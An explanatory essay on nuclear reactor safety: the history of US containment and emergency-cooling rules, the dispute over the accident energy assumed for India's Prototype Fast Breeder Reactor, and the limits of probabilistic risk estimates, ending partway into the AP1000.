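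Core melting was harder to dismiss. A larger reactor produces more decay heat, and Walker writes that the manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. Indian Point 2 would produce 916 megawatts of electricity, three times as much as the older reactor next to it, and its containment building might not hold if the core melted.

In the summer of 1966, the ACRS asked the manufacturers of Indian Point 2 and a third Dresden reactor how they would deal with a melted core. General Electric had no way to do so and offered better emergency cooling. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel of Indian Point 2, but did not regard it as a proven safeguard and, like General Electric, relied mainly on preventing the core from melting.

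General Electric later argued openly for relying on emergency cooling. According to Wellock, the company wanted to make the cooling highly redundant and then design the containment on the assumption that the cooling would prevent major core damage. Robert Richards, a General Electric executive, complained of the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment. The company argued that studying many accidents by their probability would improve safety more than strengthening the building would, and that the AEC's list of design events left out small mishaps that could become serious.

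Clifford Beck replied for the AEC that General Electric had missed the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". The Three Mile Island accident later partly supported both sides. It began with the kind of small mishap that General Electric had said the AEC was neglecting. The cooling then failed to protect the core, and the neighbours were fortunate that the containment building could withstand more than its designers had planned for.

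In August 1966 the ACRS drafted a letter calling for both more reliable emergency cooling and reactors that could withstand a melted core without it. It wanted both to be well developed within two years. The AEC's commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter, saying that it "might lead to misunderstanding by the public", and offered to set up a task force. The committee agreed, though some members protested that they had approved the Dresden and Indian Point reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out.

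William Ergen led the task force, and six of its 12 members came from industry. Ergen warned the ACRS that the task force's report might be too optimistic. In October 1967 the task force published its warning that a containment might give way within hours or days if emergency cooling failed. But its members thought designers could rely on the cooling, and they recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" to design for a melted core.

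A minority of the task force had considered dissenting because many of the conclusions about cooling were "judgments rather than solid fact". The AEC's regulatory staff also found the report too confident, since existing tests did not adequately show that the cooling would work. When the agency published the report, its press release gave no indication of the contents.

The AEC's rules and research soon reflected the change. The 1967 draft of the design criteria no longer required the containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, only to have a "substantial margin" for such a failure. The single failure criterion, which in 1965 had covered only the systems that control the nuclear reaction, now also applied to electric power and to the cooling of the core and the containment. In Idaho, the AEC had been building a small reactor called LOFT to learn what happens when a core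 loses its water and melts. It now redesigned the experiment to test emergency cooling.

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, thought the change was profound because engineers could no longer say that even the worst accident would release nothing. As he put it, they now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but so improbable that reactors were still safe.

### The evidence on emergency cooling

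By 1971 the AEC had two sets of worrying results. One came from tests in Idaho, where steam pushed most of the emergency water out of a small model reactor. The model had only one coolant loop, while a real reactor has two to four, so the water had fewer other routes to the core. The tests were therefore weak evidence that a real system would fail, but they showed that the calculations could be badly wrong.

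The other results came from Oak Ridge, where researchers heated fuel rods. Industry tests had suggested that the metal cladding would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but the researchers found that it could swell by more than 100 per cent. Swollen rods narrow the channels that carry cooling water. The manufacturers also said that cladding would not fail below 1,480 °C, but the researchers found that it became brittle after two minutes at about 1,370 °C, or after 35 minutes at about 1,065 °C.

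The AEC issued its interim criteria that June, before its task force on emergency cooling had finished its work. Besides limiting the cladding temperature, the criteria required manufacturers to assume that all the emergency water injected during the first phase of the accident, a quarter to a third of the total, would escape through the break. Walker reports estimates that, to comply, two reactors in Florida would have to reduce their peak power by 7 or 8 per cent and Indian Point 2 by 2 per cent.

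The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based in Massachusetts, called the criteria inadequate. When the licensing board for Indian Point 2 also expressed doubts, the AEC arranged a national hearing. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the other participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four US reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. Daniel Ford, an economist, and Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the critics' technical work. The hearing took 135 days over a year and a half, according to the unsigned history *Seventies*.

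Some of the strongest criticism came from the AEC's own staff. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), an account sympathetic to the critics, gives their testimony in detail.

Before the interim criteria came out, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who led the branch that studied how the cooling would perform, wrote that existing calculations could not provide "a clear basis for licensing". Norman Lauben, a member of the task force behind the criteria, testified that one quantity in the calculations might be 20 per cent lower than assumed. This difference was within the uncertainty of the measurements and could be enough for an approved system to fail to prevent a meltdown. Stephen Hanauer, who chaired the task force, thought the criteria were conservative enough but agreed that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did.

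Philip Rittenhouse, who had worked on the fuel rod tests at Oak Ridge, read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his reservations. Kendall had used Oak Ridge's data to calculate that about 85 per cent of the rods could swell enough to block 70 to 100 per cent of a cooling channel. The laboratory's associate director confirmed that Kendall had used the data properly, within the limits of their accuracy.

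The defenders also had a substantial case. Walker points out that the required calculation made several pessimistic assumptions: the largest pipe broke completely, none of the early water reached the core, and every fuel rod became equally hot. Other experiments, including tests of systems that spray water on the core, had matched the predictions. If doubts remained, the AEC could order plants to run at lower power. Milton Shaw, who directed the AEC's reactor research, testified that no important experimental data were missing, but could not recall which documents he had consulted to reach that view.

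The AEC's treatment of its researchers made the evidence harder to judge, because outsiders could not tell how many doubts had gone unreported. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research at the Idaho site, testified that Shaw's office had inhibited open discussion of safety in his laboratory's reports. Shaw answered that the reports should contain facts and avoid speculation. Rosen lost his post as the hearing began, and Haire lost his some time after testifying.

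The ACRS did not testify in person. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), it told the AEC's chairman that its advice should reach the public only as written reports agreed by the whole committee. It later answered the critics' questions in writing, under an oath signed by its chairman, Siess (1972). The committee cited 15 quantities in the cooling calculations that nobody had proved were conservative.

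In their closing statements, three of the four manufacturers called the interim criteria too strict, while General Electric was willing to keep them. Ford and Kendall argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors. The regulatory staff proposed slightly stricter criteria, which the commissioners largely adopted in December 1973.

The staff's changes had more effect than Kendall suggested when he called them largely "cosmetic". The NRC records that some manufacturers made significant changes to their fuel and that one utility closed an older plant instead of upgrading it. But his main complaint was that nobody had shown by experiment that the cooling would work, and new limits could not settle that. A federal appeals court also left the question open. It upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down or restrict 20 plants, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975)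 records, but it was judging only whether the agency had acted arbitrarily.

Better evidence came from LOFT, which ran its first large-break test with a nuclear core in December 1978. According to *Seventies*, researchers had completed 43 nuclear and non-nuclear tests by the end of 1982, and the large-break tests let them measure how pessimistic the required calculations were. A later paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that parts of the calculation were more conservative than the remaining uncertainty justified. The defenders had therefore been broadly right about the margin in a large pipe break, although, as the critics had said, nobody could demonstrate it when the AEC was licensing the plants.

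### Two assumptions about the same accident

The 1967 change made US rules inconsistent. Designers calculate the radiation dose to people nearby by assuming that a large amount of radioactive material escapes from the core into the containment building, but they calculate the pressure inside the building by assuming that emergency cooling prevents most of the damage that would cause such a release.

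The dose assumption goes back to 1962, when regulators still expected the building to hold in any accident. In the method the AEC published that year, all the noble gases and half the iodine in the core enter the building, and half of that iodine quickly sticks to surfaces. Newer methods use different fractions and spread the release over time, but they still represent a badly damaged core.

The General Design Criteria require the building to withstand the pressure from a loss of coolant, with a margin for other sources of energy, including the reaction between steam and cladding. That margin must cover a "degradation" of emergency cooling but not its total failure.

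Designers can defend each assumption separately. Assuming a large release requires them to provide a leaktight building, along with filters or sprays, even though they expect the core to stay mostly intact. The pressure from a melted core would be much harder to calculate reliably, because it depends on where the fuel goes, how much hydrogen burns and whether the molten material meets water.

The dose calculation assumes that the building leaks slowly, so its result is not a prediction for a melted core, which could break the building open. With the 1962 fractions, a core like the one at Three Mile Island would put about 16 million curies of iodine-131 into the building's air. If the building leaked 0.1 per cent of its air in a day, as the calculation assumes, about 16,000 curies would escape on the first day, before any allowance for filters or sprays. If the melted core broke the building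 open and half the air escaped, 8 million curies would be released, 500 times as much.

The July 2026 proposal would keep the assumed release and the required analysis of a loss of coolant. But the NRC would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without applying for an exemption, and propose risk-based or performance-based alternatives to other prescriptive requirements. Because the pressure rule is one of the General Design Criteria, an applicant could in principle argue for different assumptions about cooling.

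The proposal would also allow a reactor in a more populated area if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it, though the NRC would still prefer areas with few people. In 1966 the ACRS accepted the dependence on cooling for remote sites but asked for more protection nearer cities. Its reasoning would apply again to any large water-cooled reactor that used the new option.

### When cooling depends on the containment

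Other systems can also depend on the containment. *Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes a Michigan plant whose containment buildings hold baskets of ice to condense escaping steam. The emergency pumps take water from storage tanks and then switch to the sump, where condensed steam and melted ice collect.

In 1997 an NRC inspection team found that some of this water would be trapped behind walls. In one area it had to rise nearly 21 feet (6.4 metres) before it could flow through a hole into the sump. A large pipe break would release enough steam to fill these spaces quickly. After a small break, the tanks might run dry before the sump held enough water, and all the pumps could run short at the same time. The flaw had gone unnoticed for about two decades. The owner fixed it by drilling holes lower in the walls.

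A longer dispute concerns the pressure in the building. A pump lowers the pressure of the water at its inlet. If the water is already close to boiling, steam bubbles form there and then collapse inside the pump, which can reduce its flow or damage it. Engineers express the margin against this as a height of water.

Suppose a pump needs a margin of 6 metres. It stands 4 metres below the surface of the water, and friction in the pipe and strainer reduces the margin by 1 metre. With the building at ordinary atmospheric pressure and the water at 80 °C, the margin is about 8.7 metres. At 95 °C it is only 4.8 metres, which is too little. An extra 0.12 bar in the building would make up the difference, and a serious pipe break would normally raise the pressure by far more.

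The AEC's first safety guide, issued in 1970, told designers not to count on the extra pressure in the building, so that the pumps would work even if it leaked. Some older plants could not meet this standard, and the NRC let them take credit for part of the pressure. More owners asked for the same credit when they wanted to run their reactors at higher power, which would make the water hotter in an accident. The state of Vermont opposed the credit for the Vermont Yankee plant, but in 2006 the NRC gave the plant permission to raise its power by 20 per cent.

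Owners argued that a loss of coolant and a serious leak in the building were very unlikely to happen together. They also pointed out that the calculation already assumed unusually hot water and that many pumps can run for a while with too little margin. Replacing or lowering the pumps could be expensive and would protect against that unlikely combination.

The objection is that one hole could then defeat two barriers. If someone had left a valve in the containment wall open, the pressure would fall, the pumps might fail, the core could overheat, and radioactive material could escape through the same valve. ACRS members were reluctant to give up the independence of cooling and containment where an owner had a practical alternative. In 2011 the NRC's commissioners allowed the practice to continue, with closer attention to the uncertainties.

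Crediting the pressure also reverses the usual cautious assumption. Analysts overstate the pressure when checking the strength of the building, but they have to understate it when checking the pumps, for instance by assuming that the sprays cool the air very effectively. A single calculation of the accident therefore cannot be conservative for both checks.

### What a shared failure does to the numbers

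Suppose that an initiating event happens once in 1,000 years, and that emergency cooling then fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Suppose also that the containment fails in 1 of every 100 accidents that severely damage the core, for reasons unrelated to the cooling. The frequency of a large release is

1/1,000 per year × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000 per year.

If the containment is instead certain to fail whenever the cooling fails, the last factor becomes 1:

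1/1,000 per year × 1/1,000 × 1 = 1/1,000,000 per year.

The release is now 100 times as frequent, although the core is no more likely to melt. The last factor in each line is the **conditional containment failure probability**, the chance that containment fails given severe core damage.

Now add a loss of all electric power that happens once in 100,000 years and disables both the cooling and the containment's own heat removal. It needs no further failure to cause a release, so its frequency adds directly to the total:

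1/1,000,000 + 1/100,000 = 11/1,000,000 per year,

or about once in 91,000 years. That is 1,100 times the first answer.

| Assumption | Severe core damage, per year | Large release, per year | Chance that containment fails after core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment independent of cooling | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| Containment fails whenever cooling fails | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 100% |
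| The same, with the power loss added | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 100% |
| Power loss added, but containment independent of both cooling and power | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9.1 million | 1% |

The best improvement depends on which row describes the plant. In the second row, making the cooling ten times as reliable makes a release ten times rarer, which is the result General Electric hoped for in the 1960s. In the third row, the same improvement makes releases only 8 per cent less frequent, because most releases come from the power loss. The fourth row represents a plant whose containment building can remove its own heat without electricity. The core melts as often as in the third row, but a release is 100 times less frequent.

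With a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the power loss would fall outside the design basis under both Licensing Modernization and DG-1454. The original initiating event would fall inside it, and the analyst would credit the cooling and find no large release. Yet in the third row, the power loss causes ten of every eleven releases.

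## A dispute over assumed reliability: India's fast breeder reactor

India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor is at Kalpakkam, on the coast south of Chennai. It has two separate systems for stopping the chain reaction. Engineers usually size the containment building of a water-cooled reactor on the assumption that emergency cooling works, but the Indian designers sized theirs for an accident in which both shutdown systems fail and the core destroys itself, the only case in which they expect to need the building. Since 2008 they and their critics have argued about how violent that accident could be, and whether its rarity justifies a fairly weak building.

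### How a fast reactor can destroy its core

At full power, the reactor should produce 1,250 megawatts of heat and 500 megawatts of electricity. It runs on plutonium and uranium oxides and turns some of the uranium in and around the core into more plutonium, which makes it a breeder. About 1,150 tonnes of liquid sodium carry the heat away. Sodium boils at about 900 °C, so the vessel does not need high pressure to keep it liquid, but hot sodium burns in air.

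A water-cooled reactor needs its water to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. If the water escapes, fission dies away. A fast reactor uses fast neutrons, which its sodium coolant slows only slightly. If sodium boils away from the centre of the core, the neutrons become faster and cause more fissions, so the power tends to rise. Near the edge of the core, losing sodium lets more neutrons escape, so the power can fall instead.

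The fuel is also not in its most reactive arrangement. If it melted and slumped into the space the sodium had occupied, it would form a denser mass and the chain reaction would speed up.

Engineers measure such changes in "dollars" of reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow. A small share of neutrons emerges seconds late, which gives control rods time to act. At one dollar above the steady state, the reaction can grow without these late neutrons, and power can multiply faster than any rod can fall.

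AERB, India's nuclear regulator, defines a core disruptive accident as a postulated whole-core accident in which the power rises rapidly, fuel melts and vaporises, and pressure builds up. The vapour then blows the fuel apart, which ends the chain reaction. Most of the energy stays in the fuel and sodium as heat. The small remainder is mechanical energy that pushes on the vessel. The containment has to withstand this energy and then the sodium fire.

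*Analysis for Mechanical Consequences of a Core Disruptive Accident* (Chellapandi, Velusamy and colleagues, 2003) traces the effects on the plant of a release of 100 megajoules, about the energy of 24 kilograms of TNT. In the first twentieth of a second, a bubble of vapour expands and pulls the vessel downwards. About a tenth of a second after the start, the sodium above the bubble hits the lid. The bolts holding the pumps and heat exchangers in the lid stretch by up to a millimetre, and the seals may fail. In less than a second, about 350 kilograms of sodium leaks into the building, where it burns.

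The designers calculated that this fire would raise the pressure by 9 kilopascals (0.09 bar), and increased the figure to 12 kilopascals to allow for errors in the fire model. The building is designed for a pressure of 25 kilopascals above atmospheric. They also set off explosives in water-filled models at up to one-thirteenth scale. The leaks they measured were equivalent to at most 234 kilograms of sodium at full scale, less than they had calculated. A model of the vessel without its internal parts survived a charge equivalent to 1,200 megajoules.

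### The critics' case

In *Compromising Safety*, Kumar and Ramana (2008) argued that 100 megajoules was too low. They objected mainly to two assumptions made by the Department of Atomic Energy, the government body responsible for the reactor.

One assumption was that only about half the core could add reactivity by collapsing. In the department's calculation, 53 per cent of the fuel had melted when the core began to blow apart. The 100 megajoules corresponded to reactivity rising by 65 dollars a second. Kumar and Ramana considered 100 dollars a second a standard starting point, and cited estimates of 100 to 200 for Clinch River, a US breeder project that was later cancelled.

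They checked this with a simple model. The core is a metre high and sodium fills 41 per cent of its volume, so fuel that slumped into all of that space would stand about 60 centimetres high. Falling 40 centimetres takes about 0.285 seconds, and they calculated that the compaction would add 27.6 dollars:

27.6 dollars ÷ 0.285 seconds = 97 dollars a second.

The fuel would also drop away from the partly inserted control rods, adding another 32 dollars a second.

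The rate matters because the energy rises steeply with it. The department's own results gave 23 megajoules at 50 dollars a second, 100 megajoules at 65, and 650 megajoules at 100, so doubling the rate from 50 to 100 multiplies the energy by about 28.

The other assumption was that only about 1 per cent of the heat would become mechanical energy. US tests with less than a kilogram of vaporised fuel had converted a fraction of 1 per cent, but British tests with 25 kilograms of molten fuel had converted up to about 4 per cent. Safety calculations for the French reactor Phénix and a US test reactor used 5 to 10 per cent. Kumar and Ramana wanted designers to assume at least 5 per cent together with 100 dollars a second. Raising the figure from 1 to 5 per cent would, in simple proportion, increase 650 megajoules to 3,250.

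They also made a rougher estimate from other reactors, whose designers had assumed roughly 0.2 to 1 megajoule or more per megawatt of heat output. This range gave 240 to 1,200 megajoules for the Indian reactor, which they rated at 1,200 megawatts.

The effect on the building depends on how the sodium burns. The department calculated 20 kilopascals for a fire in which all the leaking sodium burned as a spray, which heats the air faster than a burning pool. Kumar and Ramana estimated that this pressure would grow with the mechanical energy as follows:

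pressure = 20 × (energy in megajoules ÷ 100)^0.41 kilopascals.

| Mechanical energy | Basis | Pressure from a spray fire | Multiple of design pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | Official figure | 20 kPa | 0.8 |
| 240 MJ | 0.2 MJ per megawatt | 29 kPa | 1.1 |
| 650 MJ | 100 dollars a second, 1% conversion | 43 kPa | 1.7 |
| 1,200 MJ | 1 MJ per megawatt | 55 kPa | 2.2 |

The formula covers sodium forced past a lid that stays in place. They estimated that if the vessel burst and 15 tonnes of sodium burned as a spray, the pressure would exceed 150 kilopascals, six times the design value. They put the most sodium that the oxygen in the building could burn at 17 tonnes. But that limit assumes each oxygen molecule reacts with one sodium atom, while their fire calculations assume it reacts with four. With four, the same air could burn about 69 tonnes, so a burst vessel might be worse than they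 thought.

Kumar and Ramana proposed a larger containment building designed to withstand much higher pressure, and a core that gains less reactivity when sodium boils. Designers can reduce this gain by placing blocks of uranium among the fuel so that more neutrons escape, as they did for Clinch River. Kumar and Ramana also suggested removing fuel from the reactor earlier, because heavily used fuel rods fail at lower temperatures.

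These changes would be expensive. In a shorter article, Kumar and Ramana wrote that a less sensitive core would need 30 to 50 per cent more fissile material, and attributed the designs of both the core and the building to a wish to keep costs down. The regulator itself had recommended a design pressure of at least 30 kilopascals.

### The designers' reply

Baldev Raj directed the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research, which designed the reactor. *Design Robustness and Safety Adequacy of India's Fast Breeder Reactor* (Raj, 2009) is his letter replying to an article Kumar and Ramana published that July. It does not directly address the 1 per cent conversion or the half-core assumption.

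Raj argued that the large energies in older studies came from very pessimistic methods dating from 1956. Later experiments and calculations had shown how other effects would limit the accident, and designers abroad were assuming less energy or leaving the accident out. For the Indian reactor, the worst case was a loss of sodium flow followed by the complete failure of both shutdown systems. Raj put the chance of that double failure below one in a million a year, and the mechanical energy at less than 1 megajoule. The designers had nevertheless adopted 100 megajoules because this was the country's first power-producing fast reactor, and a safety committee had approved the figure.

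He also compared the figure with the reactor's heat output:

100 megajoules ÷ 1,250 megawatts = 0.08 megajoules per megawatt.

A megawatt is a megajoule per second, so the assumed explosion releases as much energy as the reactor produces as heat in 0.08 seconds. Raj gave lower values for four newer foreign designs: 0.024 for Russia's BN-800, 0.03 for France's planned successor to Superphénix, 0.031 for a Japanese demonstration reactor and 0.04 for the European Fast Reactor.

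### The disagreement about physics

The 0.08 is calculated correctly, but the comparison proves little. Kumar and Ramana could point to a German reactor, SNR-300, whose designers had considered up to 370 megajoules for 762 megawatts, a ratio of 0.49. Each side chose reactors that suited its case. The ratios reflect what other designers assumed, so a low ratio is reassuring only if those designers had good evidence. Raj's explanation for the downward trend was reasonable, since Kumar and Ramana agreed that better physics had reduced the earliest estimates.

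Kumar and Ramana estimated that losing sodium would add 4.3 dollars of reactivity, and Raj estimated about 2 dollars, both above one dollar. The two sides are closer than they seem, because the larger figure counts only the parts of the core where losing sodium adds reactivity, while Raj's covers the whole core, including the edges where the effect reverses. Sodium might well boil in the centre first, so the larger figure is relevant to the start of an accident.

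Raj replied that other effects would act before much sodium boiled. Hot uranium absorbs more neutrons (the Doppler effect), and hot fuel expands. He cited experiments at SEFOR, a small US test reactor, in which the Doppler effect had stopped very rapid rises in power. These experiments are good evidence that a fast reactor can check a sudden surge, but weaker evidence of what happens once fuel has melted and moved, the source of the large energies in Kumar and Ramana's paper.

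Fuel expansion is also less dependable than the Doppler effect. At Joyo, a Japanese fast reactor, the overall tendency of rising power to reduce reactivity weakened by about 45 per cent as the fuel was used more heavily. Kumar and Ramana attributed this to the fuel expanding less, and objected that the Indian calculations ignored such changes. Raj's letter did not answer this objection.

It is harder to settle how much of the core could collapse together, because nobody can melt a full-size core to find out. Kumar and Ramana's simple model assumes the whole core falls at once, although fuel in different places would probably melt at different times. They presented the result as an illustration. The department's half-core assumption may be closer to a likely accident, but that does not make it a safe limit.

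Raj's margin is also smaller than it looks. He adopted at least 100 times the energy he calculated, but the department's results rise from 23 to 100 megajoules when the reactivity rate increases by only 30 per cent. A modest error in that rate could therefore use up much of a large energy margin.

In the critics' own formula, however, 12 times the energy produces less than three times the pressure, so their larger energy figures matter less for the building than they might appear to. A pressure of 55 kilopascals is 2.2 times the design value, and the reinforced concrete model at Sandia did not leak seriously until about three times its design pressure. That model was a cylinder with a domed roof, while the Indian building is a rectangular box, so the Indian building's margin may be different. Kumar and Ramana acknowledged that too little information was public to say whether the building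 would fail.

The containment building would leak in any case. The Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor Preliminary Safety Analysis Report* (2004) specifies a leak rate of 0.1 per cent of the building's volume an hour, which is 24 times the 0.1 per cent a day used in the earlier examples for water-cooled reactors.

Much depends on whether the vessel and its lid stay together. The bare vessel model survived 1,200 megajoules, but according to an official report cited by Kumar and Ramana, the strength of the intermediate heat exchangers could be assured only up to 200 megajoules. Each exchanger weighs 43 tonnes and hangs through the lid, so if one came loose, sodium could shoot up into the building. For comparison, an assessment for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that the primary system of Clinch River, a reactor with less heat output, could accommodate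 2,550 megajoules.

Raj's argument about design pressures was stronger. Kumar and Ramana had pointed out that India's newest heavy-water reactors would have containment buildings designed for about six times the breeder's pressure. Raj answered that those buildings must hold the steam from a broken pipe, whereas a sodium reactor has no high-pressure water around its core. The comparison shows that India could have built a stronger containment, but it doesn't show that the breeder needs one.

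A fairer comparison uses each building's volume times its design pressure, divided by the reactor's heat output. Among six demonstration fast reactors, Kumar and Ramana found that only Britain's Prototype Fast Reactor scored lower than India's. Japan's Monju scored about three times as high as India's reactor, and Clinch River scored 17 times as high.

### How often both shutdown systems would fail

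*Reliability analysis of shutdown system* (Kumar, Arul and colleagues, 2005) contains a calculation consistent with Raj's figure of one in a million. Its lead author, C. Senthil Kumar (not the critic Ashwin Kumar), worked at the regulator's research institute.

One shutdown system has nine absorber rods and the other has three. Electromagnets hold the rods up, and when the current stops, gravity drops them in less than a second. A loss of power therefore shuts the reactor down. Different teams designed the two systems, which use different rods, magnets and electronic logic.

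For faults affecting the whole core, Kumar and colleagues calculated that one system would fail 3.8 times in 100,000 demands and the other 2.2 times. They assumed 20 demands a year. If the two were completely independent, both would fail together at a rate of

20 × 3.8/100,000 × 2.2/100,000 = 1.7/100,000,000 per year,

or about once in 60 million years. The published answer is 0.7 in a million a year, about 40 times as often, because it allows for common-cause failures.

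Most of that answer comes from one line of the calculation. The analysts took a rod and its drive to fail 3 times in 100,000 demands. They assumed that 1 per cent of this failure rate represented a shared fault across both sets of rods, then reduced it to a tenth because the two designs partly differ:

20 × 3/100,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.6/1,000,000 per year.

The regulator's limit was 1 in a million. Without the final reduction to a tenth, the total would be about 6 in a million. Even raising the shared fraction from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent would use up the margin. The analysts reported that the total was most sensitive to this kind of failure, and put the result's overall uncertainty at up to a factor of 5.

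Some of their other choices were cautious. They did not count on operators shutting the reactor down by hand, or on the motors that can drive the rods in. The 20 yearly demands also cover many kinds of fault, so a loss of sodium flow followed by a double failure should be rarer than the total for all faults.

A wider study by Ramakrishnan, Sharma and colleagues (2012), *Insights from level-1 Probabilistic Safety Analysis of Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor*, estimated the chance of core damage from all the causes it considered at about 0.9 in a million per year, against a target of 1 in a million. It too found that shared failures dominated and that the results depended heavily on how those failures were modelled. The study covered only faults inside the plant at full power, so it left out earthquakes and coastal floods.

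Kumar and Ramana mostly do not question these failure rates in their paper. In an appendix, they argue that the core might overheat even if the rods dropped. In one official calculation, the sodium reached 900 °C within six seconds when its flow halved in two seconds, and within a minute when the flow halved in ten seconds. Raj pointed to heavy flywheels that keep the pumps turning after a power failure, and the design requires the main pumps to take 8 seconds to run down. This is a better answer to the two-second case than to the ten-second one.

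But according to the same appendix, the core was still producing about half its normal power. Once the rods have dropped, a reactor should produce only decay heat, a few per cent of full power. The calculation therefore appears to describe a reactor that has not shut down, which makes it weak evidence that a successful shutdown would fail to protect the core.

### Whether the 100 megajoules depends on reliability

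The failure rate of the shutdown systems does not affect the calculated energy of the explosion. Raj's estimate of less than 1 megajoule and the critics' estimate of 650 megajoules both assume that the reactor has already failed to shut down. Raj therefore does not answer the objections to the half-core and 1 per cent assumptions by citing a failure rate of one in a million.

Reliability does affect how the designers treated the accident. *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor*, an official brochure published by the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research in 2003, counts events with a yearly chance of at least 1 in a million as design basis events. The designers' limits for these events do not allow the sodium to boil, let alone the core to be destroyed. A double shutdown failure would be a design basis event at 6 in a million, but the assumed reduction to a tenth puts it at 0.7 in a million, just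 below the threshold.

The official explanations of the 100 megajoules also differ. The brochure calls it "the theoretically assessed upper bound value". Chellapandi and colleagues wrote that it came from the reactor's safety analysis. They considered the accident beyond the design basis but wrote that they included it for defence in depth. Raj described a "moderate energy release" adopted as a precaution. According to Kumar and Ramana, some earlier studies by the department had considered 200 megajoules.

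To call 100 megajoules an upper bound, the designers would have to show that nothing worse could physically happen, however rare the accident. Treating the figure as a precaution, as Raj does, requires only a judgement about how much protection such a rare accident deserves, and that judgement does depend on the shutdown systems. Raj's explanation is easier to defend as physics, but it makes the strength of the building depend more on the reliability estimate.

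The estimate also matters beyond this one reactor, because the department once projected 262,500 megawatts of breeder reactors by mid-century, equal to 525 plants of this size. If each plant had a 0.7 in a million chance of a double shutdown failure per year, one would happen somewhere about once in 2,700 years. At 6 in a million, it would be about once in 320 years. Containment strength would then matter much more than it does for a single prototype.

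### The argument since 2009

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami cut off the power for cooling, turned attention to decay heat. In The Hindu's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor 'has independent safety mechanisms'*, Raj stressed that the Indian reactor needed no water for emergency cooling. Four loops, each able to remove 8 megawatts, carry its decay heat to the atmosphere by natural circulation of sodium and air. This is an advantage over plants that need pumps, but it protects only a reactor that has already shut down.

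The dispute over severe accidents continued that year in *Economic and Political Weekly*, an Indian journal, which published Kumar and Ramana's "The Limits of Safety Analysis" in October. In December it published a comment on their article, *Inadequate basis for safety of the PFBR* (2011), with Kumar and Ramana's response.

When Kumar and Ramana wrote their 2008 paper, the department expected to start the reactor in 2010. The reactor first went critical, or sustained a chain reaction, on April 6, 2026. Tests at low power can measure how strongly the rods absorb neutrons and how the core responds to gentle warming, but not how much of a melting core would collapse at once or how much of its heat would become mechanical energy.

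## Judging claims that a system will almost never fail

The designers of India's fast breeder reactor put the chance of both its shutdown systems failing together at less than one in a million per year. The American manufacturer Westinghouse calculates that the core of its AP1000 reactor would melt about once in 2.4 million years of operation. No one has run a machine for that long, so engineers must derive such figures from other evidence.

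### What engineers use in place of a test

To show by observation alone that a reactor melts its core less than once in a million years, engineers would need about 3 million reactor-years without a core melt (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year). If the true rate were one in a million years, they would still have a 5 per cent chance of seeing no core melts in that time. The world's 400 or so reactors would take about 7,500 years to accumulate this experience.

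Aircraft engineers have the same difficulty. US regulators expect a safety-critical aircraft system to fail less than once in a billion hours. The sociologist Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that demonstrating this with a single unit would mean running it for 114,000 years without failure.

Engineers therefore divide the system into parts that fail often enough to measure. Maintenance records and bench tests show how often a pump fails to start or a valve sticks. The analyst then draws a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If cooling stops when two pumps both fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If it also stops when a shared valve sticks, the analyst adds the valve's probability. With 1 in 100 for each pump and 1 in 10,000 for the valve, the chance of losing cooling is about

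1/100 × 1/100 + 1/10,000 = 2/10,000.

Multiplying the failure rates of several subsystems soon produces very small numbers. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if the three subsystems never fail for the same reason.

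Raju's example of what can go wrong is Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant where three reactors melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. It had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be

13 × (1/10)^12 × 9/10 = about 1 in 85 billion.

The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

Modern analysts allow for failures with a shared cause, but they rarely have enough data to estimate how common these are, so they use judgement, as the analysts of the Indian shutdown systems did.

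Reviewers noticed this reliance on judgement early. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full assessment of this kind for US reactors. A panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed it and reported in 1978 that a complete calculation was impossibly difficult, and that analysts had to use simplified models, engineering opinion and, "in the last resort, subjective judgments" (quoted in Downer and Ramana, 2020, *Empires built on sand*). The NRC then said it did not regard the study's overall risk figures as reliable, but it kept the method, and regulators elsewhere adopted it.

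### The approval of the AP1000

Downer and Ramana argue that these assessments differ in kind from ordinary engineering knowledge. (Ramana is also one of the critics of the Indian reactor.) Engineers can design a sound bridge with imperfect theories, because small errors rarely matter and experience soon exposes large ones. Reactor analysts can't rely on either. They have to infer the failure rate of the whole plant from its parts, and when that rate is one in a million, even a small error in a test or model can matter. The plant is also a complicated mix of equipment and people that has to work for decades. If the analysts overlook a hazard in their calculation, the design probably doesn't account for it either.

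Their main example is the AP1000, which the NRC first certified in 2005. In an accident, water from a tank in the roof runs down the outside of the steel containment vessel. Air enters through openings in the surrounding concrete shield building, carries heat away and leaves at the top. The system needs no outside power and has enough water for about three days.

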